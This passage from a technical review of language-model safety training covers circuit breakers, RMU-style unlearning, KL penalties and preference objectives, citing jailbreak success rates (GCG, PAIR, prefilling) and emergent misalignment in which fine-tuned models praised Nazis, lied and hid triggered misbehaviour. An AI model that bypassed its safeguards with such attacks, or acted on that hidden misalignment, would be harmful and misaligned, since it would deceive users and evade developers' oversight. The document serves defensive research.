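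Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 20. They trained for 150 steps with 16 examples per step, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

The researchers used a language model without safety training to write the harmful requests and answers in the training data. Llama 3 refuses many such requests, so its activations on a request and answer together might reflect refusal rather than harm. For this model, the researchers also included harmful answers without the requests, which cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added examples of ordinary refusals to the retain set, so that rerouting wouldn't damage the model's existing refusals. Leaving these out lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but reduced the model's general ability.

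### Results against attacks

The test set was HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, which includes a classifier that labels whether the model complied. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
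| GCG: search for a string of odd tokens to add to the request | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR: another model rewrites the request | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling: the attacker writes the first words of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Optimized input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
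| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

R2D2 is a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG. It resisted GCG slightly better than the rerouted model did, but it did far worse against prefilling and PAIR, which supports the argument about generalization. Its low MT-Bench score is weaker evidence, since R2D2 had not received as much ordinary training as the Mistral model in the other columns.

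Prefilling attacks give the clearest support for a loss on internal states. They bypass the refusal entirely, yet rerouting cut their success rate on Llama 3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. PAIR, which only rephrases requests, remained one of the more effective attacks on both rerouted models, possibly because some of its rephrased requests produce harmful answers through activations that the training data didn't cover.

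Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B, combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. It did best on every test, including the ability tests, but the published results don't separate the effect of the rerouting loss from that of the other methods.

Zou and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, improved resistance in other categories more than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Rerouting therefore generalizes across attacks more readily than across topics, and a developer would still have to list the kinds of harm in advance.

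All these tests used single requests, not longer conversations. Within two months, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original claims may overestimate robustness.

Rerouting had little effect on measured capabilities, including the MT-Bench scores in the table. Average accuracy on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed at 65.4% for Mistral and fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama 3. The rerouted models refused more often. On 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, compared with 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus.

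A later replication found a somewhat larger drop in capability. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, reports that the public circuit-breaker model scored 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the original Llama 3 8B, an odd result for a safety method. When the researchers retrained it with the official recipe, the score fell by 0.18 points, or about 3% of their baseline. They didn't investigate the cause. Comparisons between a new loss and circuit breakers should therefore use a retrained circuit-breaker model, since the public model's ability may come from something other than the published recipe.

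Zou and colleagues also applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images. Attackers can alter an image slightly so that the model complies with a harmful request. This worked 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% of the time after rerouting. A written safety instruction didn't help (96.2%). They also tested rerouting on function calling, in which the model operates tools such as email. On 100 harmful requests, Llama 3 8B complied 58% of the time, or 82% when the attacker forced its reply to begin with a function call. Rerouting reduced these figures to 8% and 14%, and the model's score on a standard function-calling test rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

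### What rerouting changes inside the model

Zou and colleagues examined the activations of rerouted models after prefilling an answer with the opening words of instructions for making a drug. In Llama 3, the activations turned away from their original direction while the model was still reading the prefilled words. The change began at layer 10, the first layer where the loss applied.

In a test on Mistral, the researchers disguised the drug's name with hyphens, and the activations barely changed direction during the prefilled text. The circuit breaker still worked, but only once the model started writing. The model began to continue the answer, and then its output became meaningless. So the internal state depended partly on the phrasing, contrary to the simplest form of the argument for generalization.

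Activations on harmful text also often grew much larger in norm, although the loss doesn't reward this. Rerouting therefore seems to have partly the same effect as RMU, in that the later layers receive large, unfamiliar vectors and the model outputs gibberish.

The researchers also tried the RMU loss on the same task. On Llama 3 it failed to converge. On Mistral it reduced the average success of six attacks to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but the MT-Bench score fell to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for rerouting. They also tried pushing activations towards a new random vector at every step, which worked if all the vector's entries were positive and failed if the entries were centred on zero. Vectors with only positive entries point in broadly similar directions, so they probably add up to a consistent target, while centred ones cancel out.

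Zou and colleagues tested an alternative to rerouting that takes less compute and needs no custom training of the language model. They trained a small classifier to recognize harmful activations and stopped the answer as soon as any token triggered it. They set its threshold so that it interrupted harmless requests about as often as the rerouted model refused them. Averaged over five tests, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 32.6% of the time with the original model, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with the rerouted model. For Mistral, the figures were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%.

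So a company that controls its own servers could get most of the benefit by monitoring activations. However, the comparison is biased toward the classifier because the attackers didn't know about it and didn't try to fool it. With an open-weight model, an attacker could switch the classifier off.

### Later versions

**Choosing the target.** RMU's scale c is awkward to set because what counts as a long activation varies between models. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the two larger models. Adaptive RMU sets the scale automatically. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives Adaptive RMU's target as β × ‖h₀‖ × u, so the target's length is a fixed multiple of the original activation's. With β = 5, activations of length 3.2 and 20 get targets of length 16 and 100. The same paper includes a variant that adds random noise to the original activation,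 which gives different tokens different targets. RMU and Adaptive RMU are still standard baselines, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

The direction of the target matters for the model's other behaviour, though not for forgetting. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness in the model. Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B became more truthful on a standard test while losing the hazardous knowledge. A related method, RAd, produced larger gains in truthfulness with about the same unlearning. An unlearning loss can therefore change behaviour that WMDP and MMLU don't measure, and somebody could use that to add a harmful trait.

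**Excluding the main directions.** Activations vary mostly along a few main directions. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), much of the change RMU makes to activations is along these directions, where further training can easily reverse it. The paper's variant, RMU-MCU, removes the activation's components along the main directions before computing its distance to the target.

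In the earlier example, the activation was (3, −1), the target was (6, 8) and RMU's gradient was (−6, −18). If the first coordinate is the main direction, RMU-MCU replaces (3, −1) with (0, −1) and the gradient becomes (0, −18), so training pushes the activation only along the minor direction. Finding the main directions requires a set of activations from before training.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) introduces SRMU for a similar reason. The paper objects that RMU disturbs every feature of an activation alike, although hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. SRMU instead pushes only selected features and replaces RMU's random direction with a more informed one.

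If RMU succeeds completely, every token of forget text has the same activation at the layer it targets. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that a person's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. The later layers receive the same vector for both parents, so the model has to give the same answer when asked about either parent's job.

The paper's own loss, PINT, penalizes only statistical dependence between activations on the forget text and the text that follows. The activations for the two parents can still differ, as long as the difference doesn't help predict their occupations. The researchers prove that whenever RMU's forget term is small, PINT's is small too. The reverse need not be true, so PINT can in principle reach the same goal while disturbing the model less.

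*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. The method requires no training, only a search for the best layer and strength. On Zephyr 7B, it cut WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. This is about as good as RMU's result on the same model, which suggests that much of the effect of RMU's loss on this test comes from moving activations at the right moment.

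Prenkaj and colleagues freeze the model too. Their small modules multiply each selected activation by a gate between 0 and 1, and the loss reads only the gates:

loss = average gate on forget text + λ × (average gate on retain text − 1)²

With λ = 1, gates of 0.03 on forget text and 0.82 on retain text give a loss of 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. If the modules couldn't distinguish the two kinds of text, the lowest possible loss would be 0.75, with gates of 0.5 on both. In the experiments, the average gates were between 0.01 and 0.06 on forget text and between 0.79 and 0.85 on retain text. Training used 14 GiB of memory, compared with 71 GiB for the older methods, because no gradient has to pass through the language model.

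Prenkaj and colleagues conclude from their tests that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to reach. That can't be true of the whole system, because the original weights are intact and deleting the modules restores the original model. Like redirection at run time, the method suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

**Successors to circuit breakers.** *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) puts the circuit-breaker loss into a wider family. A triplet loss compares an item with one it should resemble and one it should not:

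loss = max(0, distance to the first − distance to the second + margin)

The rerouting term is a triplet loss in which the first distance is zero, the second is one minus the cosine, and the margin is 1. In the example above, this gives 0 − 0.04 + 1 = 0.96, as before. The retain term is a triplet loss with the second distance and the margin set to zero. Each term therefore uses only one of the two distances that a triplet loss compares.

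The paper also covers RepBend, another defence, which pushes harmful activations away from their original values. Its loss has no lower bound, so researchers have to stop training at the right moment, as with gradient ascent. The proposed replacement adds a margin beyond which the loss stops pushing the activations.

### Model sizes and use by developers

Gray Swan's Cygnet seems to be the only published case of a company building one of these losses into its own model, and Gray Swan isn't a frontier developer. Li and colleagues proposed that large labs unlearn hazardous knowledge before serving a model, including any version a customer had fine-tuned, and give vetted biologists and security researchers access to the original. The large labs don't appear to have published an account of doing this with RMU or rerouting.

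The labs describe other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of closed frontier models often combine training interventions, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies. "Training interventions" could include a loss on activations, so the labs may use one without saying so. The paper also lists unlearning and tamper-resistant training among the unsolved problems for open-weight models.

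The largest models in the published experiments are small by current standards. The RMU experiments used models as large as Yi 34B and Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion. Most later work uses models of that size, and the 2026 papers on redirected activations and on truthfulness still use Zephyr 7B, a model from 2023. Researchers do this partly so they can compare their results with published ones. Larger models are also harder to train this way. Rerouting an 8-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on one GPU, but a trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one GPU, and the hosted services can't run these losses.

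## Experiments with KL penalties and preference objectives

Fine-tuning on a narrow or even harmless task can make a model less safe in general. Unlike unlearning and rerouting, which are meant to change how a model behaves, a KL penalty is meant to prevent this by preserving most of the model's behaviour while it learns something new.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with vulnerable code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper that reproduced their results. The users in these examples never ask for insecure code, and the answers never mention the flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*, that the tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave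 dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

How often the models give misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it picked afterwards because their answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect.

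The team discovered the problem using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but the service's fixed set of losses does not allow testing a remedy that adds a term to the loss.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused emergent misalignment, as training on bad code does. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues used unlearning to make models stop refusing requests in one narrow area, and the models became misaligned in other areas too.

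Fine-tuning on harmless data usually does less damage than fine-tuning on harmful data, but it can still weaken refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 23.4% after fine-tuning to summarize conversations and 15.4% after fine-tuning to write database queries. Gemma 7B's compliance rate stayed below 3% on the same tasks.

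*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why this happens. Early in training, updates for an unrelated task barely move the weights in the directions that matter for safety. But the training path curves, so the drift in those directions grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does 16 times the damage. If that's right, a defence that identifies the safety-relevant directions only once, at the start, will miss most of the harm.

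Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar delay in practice. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Of the seven runs that showed this misalignment, five had learned at least 90% of the coding task before it appeared. One DeepSeek run had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 but was not yet significantly misaligned.

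Stopping training early can reduce misalignment without changing the loss, if the service saves checkpoints along the way. Schreiber and Goldstein had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 0.03 times its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### What the weight of a KL penalty trades off

The alternative is the KL penalty from earlier, which adds λ times the divergence from the reference model to the task's cross-entropy.

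Suppose every training example begins with "Sure", and the vocabulary has only two tokens. Cross-entropy alone would push the probability of "Sure" to 1. With the penalty, training settles where a further increase would cost as much in divergence as it gains in cross-entropy. That point depends on λ and on how likely "Sure" was in the reference model:

| λ | Final probability if the reference model gave 0.1 | Final probability if the reference model gave one in a million |
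|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

A larger λ preserves the original behaviour better, but it also makes outputs that the reference model gave very low probability hard to learn. This applies equally to bad habits, such as insults, and new skills, such as using a new notation.

### Comparing defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues tested this penalty with λ = 0.1 against several other defences, on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: insecure code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B. Besides the KL penalty and LDIFS, the distance penalty on activations, they tried:

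- *Persona vectors.* The researchers add a direction that represents "evil" to the model's activations during training. The model then has less need to change its weights in that direction to fit the bad data.
- *Inoculation prompting.* During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant, so that it may learn to misbehave only when told to.
- *Safe data.* The researchers mix in 5% of ordinary questions with good answers. In a more selective version, they score each answer by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predict it than an aligned model does, and keep the highest-scoring ones that aren't refusals.

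The table shows their results as percentages of answers, averaged over the four datasets. The researchers count bad answers in the trained domain as a success here, because the model has learned its task. They want a defence that stops the behaviour from spreading beyond that domain but still lets a customer teach the model something unusual.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain |
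|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random safe data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment and almost all the incoherence, but it also halved how much the model learned. LDIFS had no effect, even though it uses activations. This is weak evidence about activation losses in general, because the researchers tried only one kind, with weights of up to 1.0.

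Selected safe data looks best in this table, but on Qwen2.5-32B the KL penalty gave a lower average rate of general misalignment. The rate was 2.8% with the KL penalty, 4.5% with selected data and 30.3% without a defence. Each figure comes from a single run, so small gaps between methods may be noise.

The KL penalty can stop a model from learning a benign task. In one such task, the model simplifies algebra in which the operators have swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean "×". Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

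The formula alone doesn't explain the total failure on swapped operators. According to the first table, λ = 0.1 should let a model learn even an answer to which it had assigned a one-in-a-million probability. One possible cause is the mismatch between summed and averaged losses described earlier. If a program averages the cross-entropy but sums the divergence, λ = 0.1 acts like λ = 10 on a 100-token answer.

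In reinforcement learning, accuracy falls steadily as the KL weight increases. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics with GRPO, which raised accuracy from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty. Accuracy reached 88% with a KL weight of 0.1, 78% with 0.3 and 61% with 1.0, the last of which is lower than before training. The persona vector, which was effective in supervised fine-tuning, cut accuracy to 38% at the strength used in the other experiments.

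The protection also ends when the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others, who found that the misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty. A customer who can download the weights can therefore easily undo this defence.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that starts strong and decays during training, so that the model can learn the task later on. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait, such as a preference, from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. On a programmable API, the decay takes one extra line in the training loop.

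### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues give a reason to distrust low misalignment rates. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models looked aligned on the usual test questions, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the mix was insecure code.

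Then the researchers added a system prompt that asked for answers as Python strings. The questions were still about everyday matters, but the format resembled the training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on data that was 20% insecure code, and 25.0% of the time when the share was 90%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2% and 43.3%.

A second experiment trained models on recipes in which only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt was about a fishing trip instead. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations didn't remove the hidden behaviour from models trained on insecure code, and inoculation prompting also left some of it.

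This matters for the comparison above because mixing in safe data was the best defence there, and Kaczér and colleagues' main results don't include a test with cues from the training data. The KL penalty might do better, since it hinders the model from learning the harmful examples. It halved misalignment in the trained domain, which suggests that it would weaken the hidden behaviour but not eliminate it. Testing this on an open-weight model would be fairly inexpensive.

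### Constraining the first few tokens

A plain KL penalty treats every position in an answer the same way, but Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, teaching the model to start with something like "I cannot". As evidence, they tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

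Fine-tuning can undo safety training by changing very little. When Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on 100 harmful examples, its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed most.

Their remedy is a loss that limits how far each token may rise above its probability in the reference model:

loss = −sum over tokens of (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log(p/q))

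The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight, 2σ(−βₜ × log(p/q)). The weight starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the token's probability p rises above its initial value q. (NPO's weight follows the same curve in the opposite direction, falling as a text becomes less likely.) βₜ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 afterwards.

Suppose a harmful example contains a token that the reference model gave a probability of 0.01, and training has raised it to 0.1. If the token is at the third position, its weight has fallen to 0.02, so training has almost stopped raising its probability. If it is at the fiftieth position, its weight is still 0.89.

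On Llama 2, this worked well:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples that teach absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Summarizing conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
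| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The loss needs only the logprobs of the tokens in the training text, plus stored logprobs from the reference model, so it runs on any programmable API. A fine-tuning provider could also apply it to every customer's job, as Qi and colleagues recommend.

The result didn't hold up well on a newer model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples mixed in. With the constrained loss, the model still complied with 80.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 94.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also failed to learn the mathematics, with an accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 56.6% before any training and 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it carefully, but a gap this large is hard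 to explain by tuning alone.

Their own loss, PACT, applies at every position but constrains only certain tokens. The researchers choose these by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful requests and taking the 50 tokens whose probability rose most. The list starts with "I", "'m" and a comma, and includes "cannot" and "but". When they raised the scores of these 50 tokens in the base model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens had no effect.

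PACT adds a KL penalty over these tokens alone and gives more weight to the more important ones. If a training example pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, the reference model also receives that text as input and may itself assign a low probability to a refusal. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of reference probabilities, which the model computes without the request in its input.

On the mathematics task, PACT cut HarmBench compliance to 29.5% with an accuracy of 80.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached 0%. Wang and colleagues then added its parts one at a time, on a news classification task:

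| Version of the penalty | HarmBench compliance | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| KL over the 50 tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| With weights on the tokens | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| With reference probabilities that ignore the request | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| With that last effect fading later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

The paper presents the choice of tokens as its main idea, but restricting the penalty to those tokens accounts for only four points. The largest gain came from removing the request from the reference model's input. Nobody seems to have tried that change with an ordinary KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, where it might also produce most of the gain.

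PACT needs the logprobs of 50 named tokens at each position, which an interface like Tinker's could supply if its limit on named tokens is high enough. Choosing the tokens requires the base version of the model, which developers of closed models don't usually offer.

Qi and colleagues also tried a data-based remedy, training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, such as "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request". Attacks that prefill five harmful tokens then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The loss must skip the harmful words, or training would teach the model to write them. Customers can therefore use this method only on a service that lets them set token weights to zero.

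### Self-distillation

Another way to limit drift is to train the model on answers it generates itself. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards someone else's exact wording, including many choices that have nothing to do with the task. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt. In SDFT, a method described in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), that help is a worked demonstration. The student answers without seeing the demonstration, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

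For safety, the teacher's help can be an instruction to consider whether a request is dangerous. Suppose the student begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.6, and the teacher does so with probability 0.05. With the reverse KL estimate described earlier, a sampled "Sure" gets a coefficient of log(0.6/0.05) = 2.48, so training lowers its probability. A word that both models give a probability of 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0. The penalty therefore mostly affects words whose probability changes when the model is given the instruction.

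In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) found that most of the updates fell on the early tokens that determine whether the model complies. The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability that safety training often causes. Compared with training on answers the model had written in advance, their method improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning at five model sizes, by 8.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained on only about 2% of the tokens and got better results than training on all of them.

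Whether the student or the teacher writes the training answers seems to matter a good deal. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transferred safety from a teacher to a student, both 1.7-billion-parameter models, and then fine-tuned the student on mathematics. Safety lasted best when the student had written the answers during training. When the teacher had written them, the result could be worse than with ordinary safety training. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model learning to code forgot less with self-distillation on its own answers than with supervised training on the teacher's.

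*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) warns that the method fails differently in safety training than in tasks with checkable answers, because safety and expressiveness are entangled in the teacher. The paper therefore calibrates the teacher before distilling from it.

Researchers can compute the sampled version of these losses through an interface that generates text and returns logprobs, since the teacher and student can be the same hosted model with different prompts. With a fixed menu of losses, they can only imitate the weaker form, in which the teacher writes all the answers in advance.

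### Preference objectives beyond DPO

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, and researchers have proposed many replacements for it. Here, s is an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, log(p/q), m is the margin, s(better) − s(worse), and a is an answer's average logprob per token.

| Objective | Loss | Weakness of DPO it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β × m) | |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | (m − 1/(2β))² | The margin can grow without end |
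| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | 1 − σ(β × (s − K)) for a good answer; 1 − σ(β × (K − s)) for a bad one | Every example must be a pair |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | −log σ(β × (a(better) − a(worse) − γ)) | It needs a reference model, and length affects the score |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Cross-entropy on the better answer − λ × log σ(log of the odds ratio) | It needs a reference model and usually a separate round of supervised training |

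**IPO** trains the margin toward a target of 1/(2β). In the earlier DPO example, the better answer's logprob had risen by 2 and the worse one's had fallen by 3, so m = 5. With β = 0.1, the target is also 5, so IPO's loss is zero and training on that pair stops, while DPO's push is still at 76% of its starting strength. If the margin grows to 8, IPO's loss is 9 and training shrinks the margin, whereas DPO keeps widening it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result of this continued widening as overfitting, in which the model memorizes the pairs.

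**KTO** needs only a label for each answer, good or bad. Its baseline K is the average log-ratio in the current batch. With K = 0 and β = 0.1, a good answer whose logprob has risen by 2 has a loss of 0.45, and a bad one whose logprob has fallen by 3 has a loss of 0.43. Each label has its own weight, so a developer with nine good examples for every bad one can count the bad ones nine times as much. The loss pushes hardest on answers whose log-ratio is near K, and the push fades in both directions. A mislabelled answer therefore has little influence if its log-ratio is far from K in the direction opposite its label, which fits the guide's advice to use KTO for noisy thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

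The loss for bad answers could also serve for unlearning, since, like NPO, it needs no better alternative.

**SimPO** drops the reference model and compares average logprobs per token, as SimNPO does for unlearning. Suppose the better answer has 20 tokens and a logprob of −18, and the worse one has 25 tokens and a logprob of −25. The averages are −0.9 and −1.0, a gap of 0.1. If the target gap γ is 0.4, the loss still pushes strongly towards a wider gap. According to *SLIME* (2026), dividing by length stops the model from raising its score just by changing how long its answers are. But without a reference model, nothing in the formula keeps the model near its original behaviour. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes α-DPO as a compromise, with a setting that ranges from SimPO at 0 to DPO at 1.

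**ORPO** trains on the better answer with ordinary cross-entropy and adds a term that compares the odds, p/(1 − p), of the better and worse answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classifies it as a method that merges supervised and preference training into one stage.

The supervised term may also help with a problem that a finite margin doesn't fix. DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. If the better answer's logprob drops from −20 to −25 and the worse one's from −22 to −40, the margin is 13 and the loss is 0.24, lower than the 0.47 in the earlier example. The lost probability goes to answers that are neither the better nor the worse answer in the data. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and reports that Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after DPO training meant to make it refuse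 unsafe requests.

IPO has the same problem because its loss also depends only on the margin. KTO and ORPO each have a term that rewards the better answer independently of the worse one. In this example, KTO's loss for the better answer would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, so training would resist the drop in that answer's probability. This is a plausible advantage for safety training, but the argument is based only on the formulas.

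Few experiments compare these objectives on safety, and the most direct one is hard to interpret. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and other small models with six objectives and measured how often jailbreak prompts worked afterwards. With little training data, the objectives hardly differed. With more, ORPO had the lowest average attack success rate on school mathematics, at 6.8%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 9.1% for DPO. At the largest budget, ORPO had an attack rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%. Inoculation prompting had a slightly higher attack rate, 9.3%, but an accuracy of 73.5%, so most developers would probably prefer it.

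Vennemeyer and colleagues also conclude that a KL penalty limits the growth in vulnerability. But in their table it has the highest average attack rate on mathematics, 11.5%, and the objectives are within the margin of error of each other on the other three datasets. The printed formula for the KL penalty subtracts the divergence, which would reward drift, and the one for DPO omits the reference model. These may be misprints, but the paper is weak evidence on either method. The training data also differed slightly, since DPO and ORPO used pairs of safe and unsafe answers and supervised fine-tuning did not.

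In experiments on ordinary helpfulness, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that conclusions about data don't carry over between objectives. One method of choosing preference pairs worked well with DPO but lost much of its advantage with IPO and SimPO, which the paper describes as more sensitive to drift. Two other methods stayed near the top with all three objectives.

### What a DPO endpoint can't test

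A customer limited to a fixed menu of losses that includes DPO can reproduce IPO's finite margin without a new loss. If they include each preference pair several times, with the labels reversed in 38% of the copies, the gradients from the two label orders cancel when σ(β × m) = 0.62, where m is the margin. With β = 0.1, m is about 5, the same as IPO's target. A researcher could use this to test whether refusals erode because the margin keeps growing.

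Swapping labels can't help with likelihood displacement, because DPO always pushes the logprobs of the two answers by equal and opposite amounts. No set of pairs makes it reward one answer independently of the other. Testing whether a supervised term prevents the collapse in refusals requires a loss that contains both the supervised term and the DPO term. Running supervised fine-tuning and DPO one after the other is a different experiment, because the second job can undo the first.

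A researcher using a DPO endpoint also cannot study the effect of removing the reference model, because the endpoint keeps it in the loss at every value of β. SimPO drops the reference, which ties a DPO-trained model to its original behaviour, and α-DPO would let a researcher weaken that tie gradually and measure the effect on safety. In DPO, the reference also protects only the answers in the data. To protect replies to unrelated questions during preference training, a researcher would have to add a KL penalty on other text.

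Records of a model's worst failures usually contain only the bad answer. DPO needs pairs, so someone has to write a better answer for each record, and the model then learns that writer's style as well as the correction. KTO can train on the unpaired records directly and might fix the failures with fewer side effects, but researchers can't test this through an endpoint that only offers DPO.

Researchers also cannot use such an endpoint to test whether emergent misalignment depends on the objective. The experiments described above produced it with supervised fine-tuning. A researcher could train on the same insecure code with DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, using it as the preferred answer (or, for KTO, as an answer labeled good), and compare how far the misalignment spreads. All four losses need only logprobs, so a programmable API can run the comparison on an open-weight model.

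## Tests of whether unlearned abilities come back

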